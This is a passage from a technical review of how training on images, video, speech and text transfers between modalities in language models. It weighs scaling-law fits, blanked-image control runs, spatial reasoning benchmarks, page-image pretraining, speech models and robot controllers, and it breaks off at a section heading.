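Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found that images make text prediction slightly worse, not better. They used 268 training runs on text, images and audio, with mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.3 billion total parameters. When no data is repeated, their formula for the loss on modality m is

$$L_m = E_m + \frac{A_m}{\left[N e^{c_m(1-h_m)}\right]^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{B_m}{\left[D_m e^{\sum_{k \neq m} v_{k\to m} h_k}\right]^{\beta_m}}$$

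where $h_k$ is the share of training tokens that come from modality k. The formula treats the other modalities as changing the effective size of the model and the effective amount of data. A negative $c_m$ means that they take up capacity that modality m could have used. A negative $v_{k\to m}$ means that modality k interferes with learning m, and a positive one means that it helps.

For text, c was −0.46 and the coefficient for images was −0.558. A model trained on 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens would have the same loss on text as a model with 4% fewer parameters trained on 5% less text and no images. The coefficient for audio was slightly positive, but it varied so much when Khandelwal and colleagues left out one model size at a time that they treat audio as having no effect on text.

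This mixture has the same ratio of image to text tokens as Wu and colleagues' r = 0.1, where the multimodal data helped a little. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Khandelwal and colleagues' models also had to predict the image tokens, while Wu and colleagues' models only took images as input. Transfer from text to images provides some evidence for this, as Khandelwal and colleagues found that text helped their models describe images but made them worse at generating them.

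But generating images can't be the whole explanation, because Tong and colleagues' models also generate images and their text perplexity is little or no worse. Those models either had separate feed-forward layers for text and images or developed specialised experts. Khandelwal and colleagues found no such division among their experts and suggest that sharing experts between text and images caused the loss of capacity. If so, the interference is a network design problem that developers can reduce.

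Their results also cast doubt on the claim that vision needs more data than language. The table compares how the best model size and number of tokens grow with compute in each study.

| Study | Data | Model-size exponent | Token exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, dense | Text | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| | Captioned images | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 |
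| | Images | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, experts | Text | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| | Images | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Wu and colleagues, experts | Text | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| | Text in multimodal data | 0.62 to 0.69 | 0.31 to 0.38 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, experts | Text | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Images with captions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Audio | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The model-size exponent for text alone ranges from 0.41 to 0.65, so the choice of data, network and fitting method matters at least as much as the modality. Only Tong and colleagues found that vision needs much more data than language. They were also the only ones to train on image vectors with noise added, while Khandelwal and colleagues turned images into codes and predicted them like words. The greater need for data may therefore come from training on noised vectors rather than from images themselves.

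### What a removed ceiling would look like

Multimodal training could shift the curve of text loss against compute sideways, make it steeper, or lower the level at which it flattens out. In the scaling law $L = E + (C_0/C)^b$, where $L$ is text loss and $C$ is compute, a sideways shift changes only the fitted constant $C_0$. This is equivalent to a fixed percentage increase in compute at every scale, so a text-only developer could match it by using that much more compute. A steeper curve means a larger $b$, and the advantage would keep growing with scale. A lower level means a smaller $E$, and no amount of text-only training could reach the lowest losses that multimodal training can. Only a smaller $E$ would show that text-only training has a limit that other modalities remove, although a larger $b$ would have much the same effect in practice.

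A lower fitted floor E on plain text would be surprising, because the true floor is the entropy of the text, which training cannot change. A picture makes its caption easier to predict, but that is a different task from predicting text alone. If images lowered E on plain text, it would mean that text-only models, however large, stay above the entropy for some reason, and that training on images reduces the gap. The strong claim depends on something like this.

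None of these studies finds that multimodal training removes a limit on text performance. The synergy term in Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula lowers the floor on the average loss across two modalities, since it remains when both competition terms have vanished, but this is not the floor on text loss. Shukor and colleagues had no matched text-only models for comparison. Wu and colleagues' rule and Khandelwal and colleagues' formula both give text the same floor and slope in every mixture, so neither fit could have shown that a limit on text was removed, even if it was.

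Tong and colleagues come closest to a proper test because they fitted separate scaling curves to text-only and multimodal models. Their dense multimodal models matched the text-only ones on text across the whole range of compute, up to $10^{21}$ operations. Multimodal training seems to have left the text curve unchanged, or at most shifted it slightly sideways.

These experiments could easily have missed an effect that matters at larger scales. The standard deviation of E in Shukor and colleagues' resampling was 0.34, so a fairly large drop in the floor could go undetected. The slope is also hard to measure, because the largest runs in these studies used on the order of $10^{22}$ operations, while outside estimates put the biggest commercial runs above $10^{26}$, at least 10,000 times more. If images raised the exponent from 0.20 to 0.21, the reducible loss after another 10,000-fold increase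 in compute would be about 9% lower. That would be a valuable improvement, but a text-only developer could still match it with roughly 1.6 times the compute, so it wouldn't imply a ceiling on text-only models.

Scaling laws have successfully predicted the loss of somewhat larger models. Shukor and colleagues' law was off by about 0.6% on average for models with 8 billion parameters, twice the size of the largest dense models they used to fit it. Khandelwal and colleagues predicted the loss of a 12.6-billion-parameter model and of two text models that they continued training with images and audio. Eight of their nine predictions were within 2.6%. The exception was text loss in a run where only a fifth of the new data was text and the loss jumped and did not settle. Both tests were far below the scale of a commercial model.

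Average loss is also a poor way to detect missing knowledge. Most tokens in a text have nothing to do with how things look or move, so a model could get much better at predicting the few that do without visibly changing the loss curve. Wu and colleagues' larger multimodal models, for example, beat their text-only counterparts on mazes and maps described in words.

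## What training on images and video adds to tasks posed in text

One way to find gains that don't show up in average loss is to ask models questions in words and compare those trained on images with those that weren't. This comparison is hard to set up because, as in the scaling studies, captioned images bring extra text with them, including phrases like "a red mug to the left of a laptop". If a model trained on such data gets better at questions about left and right, it may have learned this from the words alone. Captions can also hide a benefit of training on images, because they read unlike books or articles, and a model that sees a lot of them may get slightly worse at ordinary prose even if it learned something from the images.

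Researchers have tried to get around this by blanking out the images but keeping the captions, by adding video with no words, and by giving one model pictures of document pages and another model the same documents as text.

### The same captions, with and without the pictures

In *More Than Seeing*, Wu and colleagues trained a pair of models at each of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Both models in a pair trained on 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated web pages, in the same order and with the same settings. One model received the images. For the other, the researchers replaced every image patch with the same meaningless padding vector, leaving the captions and the length of each sequence unchanged.

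Blanking the images made almost no difference to how well the model predicted plain text. At matched size and compute, the blanked model's loss ranged from 0.095% lower to 0.128% higher than the image model's, and averaged 0.006% lower.

This helps to explain why, under Wu and colleagues' scaling rule, a model trained on the same mixture of data needs about 10% less text compute to reach a given loss on text. For a model with a loss of 2.3, that saving is equivalent to lowering the loss by about 0.4%. Blanking the images changed the loss by much less than that, so the saving probably came from the extra words.

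The images did help with predicting captions. The blanked model's loss on text in the multimodal data was 3.4% higher at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% higher at the largest, which was about 24 times as big. Larger models benefit more from the images they are given, but this comparison doesn't measure what they can do with text alone.

Wu and colleagues also tested the models on 15 general benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and common sense. Their earlier study, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, includes a model of the same size trained only on the 250 billion text tokens and tested on the same benchmarks, so three models can be compared at 3 billion active parameters.

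| Training data | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Text only | 45.4 |
| Text, plus captions with blanked images | 45.8 |
| Text, plus captions with their images | 46.3 |

Across the six sizes, the image model's average ranged from 0.4 points below to 0.8 points above that of its blanked counterpart.

Social IQa, a benchmark of questions about people's motives and reactions, is an apparent exception, but the gap is probably due to chance in one pair of runs. The largest image model beat its blanked twin at all 13 checkpoints tested, by 3.7 points on average. However, the blanked model did better in three of the five smaller pairs, and the text-only model's final score fell between those of the two large models. Checkpoints from the same run share its chance variation, so a lead that lasts throughout training is weaker evidence than it seems.

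### Mazes, maps and towers described in words

The images seem to have helped with spatial reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested the models on 15 spatial benchmarks in six groups, all posed in words. The largest image model scored 44.25%, and its counterpart with blanked images scored 39.87%. The smallest model with blanked images scored 15.10%, so most of the ability came from scale, without any visual content.

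The table shows the image model's lead at the largest size, in percentage points, calculated from the scores at each of the 13 checkpoints.

| Task group | Example | Average lead | Checkpoints ahead | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planning | Plan the moves that build a tower of blocks | 5.2 | 12 of 13 | 6.6 |
| Navigation | Follow a route or a maze | 3.0 | 12 of 13 | 2.6 |
| Localisation | Find or count objects in a described scene | 2.9 | 11 of 13 | 6.5 |
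| Geometry | Name a shape from its coordinates | 0.6 | 7 of 13 | 4.1 |
| Spatial relations | Infer where A is relative to C | 0.2 | 7 of 13 | 2.8 |
| Physical common sense | Choose the better way to do a household task | −0.3 | 5 of 13 | 3.7 |

Scores on planning, navigation and localisation tasks improved steadily, but scores on the other groups did not. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first three require a model to keep track of a layout and update it, while geometry, relations and common sense tasks can often be solved with rules or remembered facts. This is plausible, but such explanations are easy to find after seeing the scores. They also acknowledge that the tasks' demands overlap and that they have not established a mechanism.

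The headline gap of 4.38 points also overstates the image model's advantage. The gap was 2.40 points one checkpoint earlier and averaged 1.9 over training. At three checkpoints the blanked model was very slightly ahead. Scores on some of the individual benchmarks vary widely from one checkpoint to the next. For example, on naming a shape from its coordinates, the image model scored 56%, 42% and 71% at its last three checkpoints.

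The other sizes are a better check than more checkpoints, because each is a separate pair of runs. The image model finished ahead in five of the six pairs on navigation and five on localisation. A fair coin tossed six times gives five or more heads about one time in nine, so neither result is conclusive alone. On planning, the image model was ahead in two pairs, level in two and behind in two, though the smaller models could hardly do the task. Overall, its lead was 0.3, 3.6, 0.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 4.4 points from the smallest size to the largest, with no clear trend.

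### What the block-stacking models got wrong

In Blocksworld, the planning benchmark, a program can check every step. Each problem starts with separate blocks on a table, which the model must stack into a particular tower. The model must write out every action, such as picking up a block or stacking it on another, and a single illegal action makes the answer wrong. The reliable method is to work from the bottom up, which takes 18 actions for a ten-block tower.

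The largest image model succeeded on 27.6% of attempts and the blanked model on 21.0%. Their scores were about 67% and 50% on towers of three or four blocks, and 16.6% and 13.0% on towers of five to twelve. Most of the extra successes therefore came from the smaller towers, although Wu and colleagues draw attention to the larger ones.

The two models also failed in different ways. In 42% of its attempts, the blanked model made only legal moves but stopped before finishing the tower, compared with 12% for the image model. On one ten-block problem, the blanked model stopped after stacking three blocks, only the first of them in its right place, while the image model built the whole tower. But the image model made about twice as many illegal moves, often by trying to pick up a block it had just covered with another.

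Part of the image model's advantage may be that it keeps going for longer. Wu and colleagues suggest that this reflects a better grasp of the tower it is supposed to build, but it could also reflect a tendency to write longer answers. The scores are consistent with both explanations. However, the image model also made more illegal moves, and arguably it should have made fewer if it had learned how stacks of blocks work.

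Wu and colleagues also read the working in 96 responses, the first from each of the 12 models on eight problems. Of the 27 answers marked correct, only 13 had consistent working, and nine contained a substantive error. In one of those nine, the largest image model followed a route across a grid of named squares, treated a move down as a move right, misplaced several objects and still named the correct destination. Eight problems are too few to estimate how often models reach correct answers through faulty working, but these errors are a reason not to treat the accuracy figures as a direct measure of spatial reasoning.

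All of these results come from single training runs, and nobody knows how much the scores would change with a different random seed. The comparison can show that the model learned something from images, but not that it learned more than it would have from extra text using the same compute, because the blanked positions use compute without teaching the model anything.

### The comparison with a text-only model

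The earlier study by Wu and colleagues is closer to the choice a developer faces, because its text-only baseline saw neither the images nor their captions. It used two of the spatial tasks in the SpatialEval benchmark, mazes and maps described in words. At the largest model size, the model trained with images scored 41.43% and the text-only model scored 35.95%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%.

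One checkpoint earlier, the text-only model had scored 40.28%, so its final result may be low by chance. Wu and colleagues report that the gap widens with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the gap was −0.3, 2.3, 6.0, 9.1, 0.4 and 5.5 points, which supports some benefit but not a steady increase. The score also rose unevenly with the amount of multimodal data, from 36.0% with none to 39.3%, 38.0% and 41.4% with 25, 50 and 75 billion multimodal tokens.

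The largest image model appears to be the same run in both studies, since its published benchmark scores match, so the earlier study does not independently confirm the blanked-image result. It does add a different baseline. The earlier study's result could have come entirely from captions that say where things are, but the blanked-image comparison makes this less likely. Both models in that comparison had read the same captions, yet the image model's lead on word mazes averaged 6.5 points over the course of training, the largest of any of the 15 benchmarks.

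### Video with no words in it

Tong and colleagues avoided the caption problem by training on silent, unlabelled video. Their models can learn from it because they predict frames as well as words. The team compared a baseline trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.

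The model trained on text and video was slightly better than the text-only baseline at predicting web text similar to the training data. The model trained on text and captioned images was the worst. The model trained on everything, including video, captioned images and robot navigation clips, was slightly worse than the baseline.

The words in the captions are the likely cause. To check this, Tong and colleagues measured how far three sets of captions were from ordinary web text, using cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of text have the same average direction in a model's representation. Captions collected from the web were at 0.196, those from a stock-photo library at 0.215, and machine-rewritten ones at 0.286. The more distant sets worsened text prediction more. Three sets is a small sample, but the result fits the video comparison well.

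On Notes, an in-house text collection that differs more from the training data than the web text does, every multimodal mixture, including the one with video, did slightly worse than text alone. The small improvement on web text therefore did not carry over to less familiar text, and adding video changed text prediction little overall.

The network's design may partly explain why. Tong and colleagues' models reserve some feed-forward layers for images. These layers are inactive when the input contains only text, so the model cannot use what they learned from video. This separation protects text from interference but leaves little room for transfer, which can happen only through the shared attention layers. Perplexity would also be a poor test of whether the video model had learned more about things like how liquids pour, and Tong and colleagues did not give their models physics questions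 in words.

### Scientific papers as pictures

The most consistent gains on text benchmarks come from training on images of document pages. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on page images from scientific papers, textbooks and technical reports. They compared this with the usual practice of training on text extracted from the PDFs.

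They started from four finished models and continued training them. The process for a page has several steps.

1. An encoder, which stays fixed throughout, turns patches of the page into vectors.
2. Software removes blank patches such as margins and puts the rest in reading order, row by row.
3. The model reads the vectors so far and predicts the next one.
4. The training program compares the prediction with the correct vector and with others from the same batch, and rewards the model for being closest to the correct one.

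The loss for the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{ii}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model's i-th prediction matches the j-th vector in the batch. With 1,000 vectors to choose from, guessing at random would give a loss of 6.9. At no point does the model receive the page's words as text tokens.

Both models also trained on the same set of about 100 billion tokens of other text, then received identical fine-tuning on questions and answers. The benchmarks contained only text. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, AIME is a mathematics contest, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has very hard expert questions. The table shows how many points higher the model trained on page images scored than the one trained on extracted text.

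| Starting model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (multimodal) | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 (text) | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (multimodal) | 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (text) | 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

All 16 differences favour the page images, which would be very unlikely if there were no real effect. The average difference is 1.7 points. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, a three-point difference is about six questions.

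Zhang and colleagues also stress efficiency. Their figure of 25% of the token budget compares only the PDFs, which took up about 20 billion tokens as images and 80 billion as text. With the other text included, the totals were 120 billion and 180 billion, a saving of a third.

It is less clear that the models learned anything from the images that helps with text tasks. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen 3.5 scored 76.24% after training on extracted text, below the 77.84% it scored without any of this training. Badly extracted text may have done some harm, in which case training on page images would compare well partly because it avoided that harm. A run with the other 100 billion tokens and no PDFs would test this, but the main comparison does not include one. The gains grew as the model trained on more visual tokens, which suggests that the pages contributed something, but it was also training on more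 ordinary text.

Even if training on the page images caused the entire gain, the gain probably has little to do with seeing the world. A page of a physics paper is mostly writing. Extraction software may jumble the symbols in a fraction, put numbers in the wrong columns of a table, and drop the diagrams, while a picture of the page preserves the formulas, tables and diagrams. The formulas and tables are text in a broad sense, and a developer with the paper's source file could get them exactly as they were typed. The diagrams are a better example of something that text leaves out, although they too were drawn by people to explain things to other people.

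To find the source of the advantage, Zhang and colleagues sorted test questions by how much they depended on figures, equations and tables. The two kinds of training did equally well when the page was mostly prose, but training on page images did better when it wasn't. This supports the idea that layout and formulas matter. But the test seems to have used questions with images, so it doesn't directly explain the gains on questions posed in text. Comparing page images with clean source files would be more informative. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their method would work for photographs or video.

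### Visual training that costs text skill

Most vision-language models start as text models, and adding vision can damage what they learned from text. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) reports results on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Scores fell 23.5 points after image instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions about pictures. With an extra stage of training on video, called video mid-training, they fell 18.6 points.

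The video reduced the damage by 4.9 points, but this is weak evidence that it taught the model anything about mathematics. Answers to questions about pictures are often a few words long, and a model that learns to answer briefly may stop writing out the steps it needs for arithmetic. If so, anything that made the later tuning less disruptive would help, whether or not it contained information about the world.

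The loss is also avoidable. In *VILA* (2023), Lin, Yin and colleagues found that mixing text-only instructions back into the tuning data reversed the loss and also improved the model's answers about images. Meta kept the language model's parameters fixed while adding vision to make Llama 3.2 Vision, which preserved its text skills but ruled out any improvement in them. The models that Wu and colleagues and Tong and colleagues trained from scratch on both kinds of data had no large loss. A drop after visual tuning therefore reflects the order and mixture of training data and is not evidence that vision and language compete for capacity in the network.

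Visual training late in a model's development can also coincide with gains on text tasks. *Kimi K2.5* (Moonshot AI, 2026) reports that the company's model improved on text benchmarks after reinforcement learning on visual problems, such as counting objects, reading charts and solving science questions with diagrams. Its score rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA Diamond, and from 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2, which tests questions about long documents. Moonshot suggests that the training made the model more certain on text questions that resemble visual ones, such as those that involve counting or picking out structured information.

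These gains are about as large as those from page images, and they come from a much stronger model than the ones in the blanked-image study. But the training problems had checkable answers, and practice on such problems improves reasoning even when they contain only text. To credit the pictures with the gains, Moonshot would need to show that the same amount of reinforcement learning on text problems helps less.

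### Word meaning

Training on images would most plausibly help a language model learn the meanings of words for visible things. The improvement in sensory ratings from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggested that it does, but those models differed in much more than image training.

Comparisons between more closely matched models find smaller gains from multimodal training. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025), Qin, Varghese and colleagues compared vision-language models with the text models they were built from. The models answered questions about scenes described in words, such as whether a scene with a dog in it contains an animal. The vision-language models generally did better. But the two kinds of model did about equally well when tested directly on which things belong to which categories, and their representations of these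 categories were similar. They differed in how they handled questions that relied on this knowledge. The vision-language models' training included answering questions about scenes, so practice at that task may explain some of their advantage.

*Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) compared text encoders trained with images to encoders trained only on text. The encoders trained with images were better at matching objects with their colours and shapes, but worse at other language tasks. But they had also learned from captions, which may mention colours and shapes more often than other writing does.

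At very small scales, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024) found that images help models learn word meanings almost exclusively when text is scarce, and that richer text sometimes cancels the benefit. In the 2024 round of BabyLM, a competition to train models on about as many words as a child hears, no entry in the track that allowed images beat the organisers' baselines.

### How large the transfer is

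The best-supported gain from training on photographs is on text problems that involve keeping track of a layout, where it is worth roughly two to four points at the largest size tested. Between 874 million and 3 billion active parameters, the blanked models' average spatial score rose by 10.8 points, or about 6 points for each doubling in size, with no sign of levelling off. At that rate, a blanked model would need to be 1.2 to 1.7 times as large to match the image model. The gain is useful, but a text-only developer could match it by using more compute.

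On physical common sense, the multimodal models scored slightly lower on average than the text-only models. This result bears most directly on facts nobody writes down, and it should lower confidence in the idea that photographs fill a large gap in what text teaches about everyday objects. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the people who wrote the questions could put both the problem and the solution into words, and similar advice may have appeared in the training text. A fairer test would use questions about things that are easy to see but rarely described, such as how dough looks during kneading.

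Repeating the largest pair of runs a few times would do the most to settle whether the spatial gain is real. If the leads scattered around zero, almost no evidence would remain that photographs improve answers to text questions. If the lead instead kept growing in much larger models while models trained on blanked images stalled, that would be the first good evidence of a limit that images remove. Video should be tested the same way. Wu and colleagues used still images only as context for predicting words. A model that has to predict what happens next in a video, with no separate layers to keep that knowledge away from its text, might learn things about motion that none of these experiments could have detected.

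## What training on text adds to images, speech and robots

Language models seem to learn little from photographs that they can use in text, but transfer from text to images is easier to find. A model trained only on text needs fairly little visual training before it can answer questions about pictures, and how well it answers them depends partly on which text it learned from.

### Which text prepares a model to see

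In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained text-only models from scratch, most with 3 billion parameters and on 30 billion tokens. They then added vision to each model with the same late-fusion recipe, using a million captioned images and 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of them with images. Because this later training was the same for every model, any difference in their scores on 16 visual benchmarks had to come from the text or from chance.

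Sixteen of the models each learned from a single kind of text. The models that did best on "vision-centric" questions, such as counting objects or judging their positions, had learned from code, mathematics and academic papers, or from writing about art and food. Ordinary web pages worked best for general recognition and for reading words in images.

To separate the effects of reasoning and visual description, Han and colleagues had a language model label segments of a 300-billion-token text collection. Some segments contained reasoning about code, mathematics or science, and some described visible things, their properties or their arrangement. They varied the share of each type from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of text fixed. Scores on visual tests rose until reasoning made up about 75% of the text. A small amount of visual description also helped, but the benefit soon levelled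 off.

In a finer search over 30 mixtures, the best was about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. The table shows the average visual score (%) at two levels of reasoning text.

| Visual description | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 60% reasoning | 31.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.5 | 32.4 | 31.6 |
| With 65% reasoning | 32.0 | 32.2 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 31.9 | 31.4 |

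All 30 mixtures scored between 30.7% and 32.7%, and each score comes from a single run, so the exact optimum is unreliable. The early peak is more believable because it appears in both rows.

Han and colleagues suggest that code helps with pictures because reasoning skills learned from text apply to any modality. In support, they found that reasoning text helped with reasoning-heavy visual questions with all three image encoders they tried. They also asked models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. The share judged sound rose from 4.5% to 9.5% when code reasoning went from 0% to 100% of the training text.

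Their largest test fits the theory less well. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one with 33% reasoning text and the other with 52%. The second model's average visual score was 1.3 points higher, but it improved most on general recognition (2.7 points) and reading text and charts (2.1). It gained only 0.7 points on knowledge questions and 0.3 on vision-centric ones, where reasoning text was supposed to matter most. The second model was also better at predicting text, so it may have done better on visual questions simply because it was a better language model.

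### Text in place of image data

Tong and colleagues trained models on text and images together from the start. When they kept the amount of visual data fixed and added text, image generation improved at every budget they tried, up to 100 billion tokens of each. The images also matched their prompts better on GenEval, a benchmark that checks for the requested objects, colours and counts.

More surprisingly, they found that a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of ordinary text answered visual questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. Models trained with unlabelled video or captioned images in place of the text also beat the specialised model, so the benefit may come more from variety than from language. Visual question datasets are also small by pretraining standards, and a model may learn little from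 repeated passes through the same data.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, compares mixtures within a fixed budget of a trillion tokens. After pretraining, every model got the same fine-tuning on questions about images.

| Text | Images to describe | Images to generate | Visual questions (%) | Text benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 32.7 | 41.9 |
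| 50% | 25% | 25% | 37.0 | 46.6 |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | 38.1 | 47.0 |
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 38.5 | 46.9 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 35.8 | 48.1 |

Increasing text from 10% to 70% of the training data cut the image data by two-thirds but still raised the visual score by 5.4 points. Beyond 70% text, the score fell as images became scarce, to 37.0% at 80% text and 35.8% at 90%.

The researchers repeated part of this comparison with models of 13.5 billion total parameters and 2 trillion tokens. They raised the share of text from 50% to 70%, cut image generation from 25% to 5%, and kept image description at 25%. The visual score rose from 41.4% to 43.1%. Generated pictures also matched their prompts slightly better, even though the model trained on a fifth as many image-generation tokens. Its loss on images rose slightly, from 0.261 to 0.272. The added text therefore seems to have helped the model follow prompts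 more than it helped with the pixels.

### Does knowledge of the world transfer?

One reason text helps image generation, according to Tong and colleagues, is that a model has to understand the prompt. There must be another reason, because in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, adding text also lowered the loss when the model generated images without any prompt. The researchers suggest that a model trained on text may learn some of the structure of the world, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts, and then use it for images.

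Another of their experiments makes this much less convincing. They trained models on 50 billion tokens of photographs and, in place of web text, 50 billion tokens of strings in which each "word" was a single letter repeated a few times. These strings contain no information about the world, yet they lowered the loss on images more than real web text did. Similarly, training on images of a single flat colour lowered text perplexity by 0.21, while training on photographs raised it by 0.08.

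According to the researchers, an easy second task leaves the network's capacity free, while a hard one competes for it. This explains why real text helps less than repeated letters, but not why repeated letters help at all. Perhaps an easy task makes the shared attention layers easier to train. The benefit shrank a lot when text and images had separate attention layers, and it turned into harm when they shared every layer. Whatever the reason, a drop in image loss alone does not show that a model used knowledge from text. Studies of this kind need a control run with meaningless text, just as studies of images need one with the pictures blanked out.

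A test with computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes gives cleaner evidence. The researchers removed a concept, such as yellow, from the image-generation data but kept it in the captions and questions. The model could then answer questions about yellow objects, but it was no better at drawing them than a model that had never encountered yellow. Shapes did not transfer either, but size, number and spatial relations did, at least partly. This resembles text-only models, which can learn how colours relate to each other without learning which colour is which.

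### Training on text for a video task

In *Grounding in the Dark*, Mishra, Sternig and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model event localisation without using any video. Event localisation means finding when something happens in a video, such as when a person closes a laptop.

1. A language model wrote 134,000 training examples, each a description of up to 100 successive moments.
2. A frozen text encoder turned the description of each moment into one vector.
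3. The text-only model Qwen3-8B learned to take the vectors and a question, and give the start and end of the event.
4. At test time, the researchers replaced the text vectors with vectors from a matching image encoder, one per video frame.

The score is the overlap between the predicted and correct intervals, divided by the total time they cover. If an event lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model answers 15 to 25, the overlap is 5 seconds out of 15, or 33%.

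The model averaged 61.5% on text descriptions. On video, it scored only 5.0% on the Charades-STA benchmark and 11.1% on QV-Highlights. The two encoders give a picture and its caption similar vectors, but image vectors as a group lie in a different region from text vectors, and the model had never received a vector from the image region. To address this, Mishra and colleagues replaced each frame's vector with the average of the closest vectors from a list of 200,000 nouns, verbs and action phrases. This raised the scores to 14.5% and 20.7%. The best model they list that learned from paired video and text reached 36.8% on Charades-STA, under a different protocol.

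Even the improved model was poor at exact timing. On Charades-STA, 40% of its answers scored at least 10%, but only 6% reached 50%. In the 2017 paper that introduced the benchmark, random choices among candidate intervals reached 50% about 8.5% of the time. The protocols differ, but the text-trained model may be no better than chance by this measure.

The method also needs more than text. The encoders had already learned from captioned images, and the researchers used labelled videos to decide how many phrases to average. The original CLIP encoders learned from 400 million image-text pairs. One captioned photograph may be enough to establish which side is left, but learning what thousands of objects and actions look like takes much more data.

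### Why speech alone is a slow way to learn language

Speech is language, so a model should be able to learn grammar and common sense from recordings. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), Cuervo and Marxer trained dozens of models on audio without transcripts and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones and sensible story endings to wrong ones. The models improved predictably with compute, but up to 1,000 times more slowly than text models.

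Suppose skill grows as $C^{\gamma}$, where C is compute. If a text model needs k times the compute for some improvement, a speech model needs

$$k^{\,\gamma_{\text{text}}/\gamma_{\text{speech}}}$$

times the compute for the same improvement. If the exponent for speech is a third of the exponent for text, an improvement that takes a text model 10 times the compute takes a speech model 1,000 times.

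One reason is that speech takes many more tokens than its transcript. Most of those tokens depend on how a sound continues or who is speaking, so most of the loss has little to do with meaning. Cuervo and Marxer found that merging common sequences of tokens into longer units did not help, so the number of tokens is not the only problem.

Developers now usually start with a trained text model and continue training it on interleaved speech and text. A training sequence might begin as speech and switch to text mid-sentence, so the model has to connect the sounds to words it has already learned in order to predict the written part. In *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025), Maimon and colleagues trained several dozen models this way and found that they improved faster with compute than speech-only models. They also found that much more of any extra compute should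 go to larger models than to more speech data, which makes sense if the model already has most of its language skills from text.

Comparisons that leave out the compute used to train the original text model overstate the advantage of starting from one. But that model usually exists already, so a developer doesn't have to train it again. Starting from scratch on both modalities is much harder. In Aghajanyan and colleagues' experiments, joint training on speech and text helped only in a model with 30 billion parameters. Better data also helps. In *Data-Centric Lessons to Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025), Udandarao and colleagues improved how they prepared and interleaved the data, and their 3.8-billion-parameter model answered spoken questions better than models up to three times its size.

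### From web pages to robot arms

Robot data is scarce because someone usually has to operate a robot to produce it, so developers try to reuse what models have learned from the web. Google's PaLM-E (2023) fed image vectors into a language model, which wrote a plan in words for separate controllers to carry out step by step. Google DeepMind's RT-2, released later that year, output the movements directly.

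1. A movement becomes a few numbers, which give the change in the gripper's position and rotation, how far it closes and whether to stop.
2. Software divides the range of each continuous number into 256 steps, so a movement becomes a short string of whole numbers.
3. A vision-language model learns to produce this string from a camera image and an instruction. Its training also includes images and text from the web, so that it doesn't forget what it learned from them.
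4. Software turns the string back into a movement, the robot carries it out, and the process repeats.

The RT-2 paper tests how much earlier vision-language training helps a robot handle unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. A 5-billion-parameter model trained only on robot data succeeded in 9% of trials. The same network succeeded in 42% when it started as a vision-language model, and in 44% when web data also stayed in the training mix. The robot learned to apply familiar movements to new objects and instructions, but it did not learn any new movements from the web.

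In a 2025 experiment, the company Physical Intelligence trained its household robot model π0.5 with and without web data. Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to how well the robot did chores in unfamiliar rooms, while removing data from other kinds of robot made it clearly worse. The web data mattered much more when an instruction named a kind of object missing from the robot data.

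These results do not isolate the effect of text, because the web data included images. *VLM4VLA* (2026) tested robot controllers built from a range of vision-language models. They consistently did better than controllers trained from scratch, but models with better general abilities did not reliably make better controllers. The main weakness was in the visual part of the model rather than the language part. Training on text seems to help a robot work out what an instruction refers to, but there is little evidence that it helps the robot move its arm.

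### Comparing the two directions

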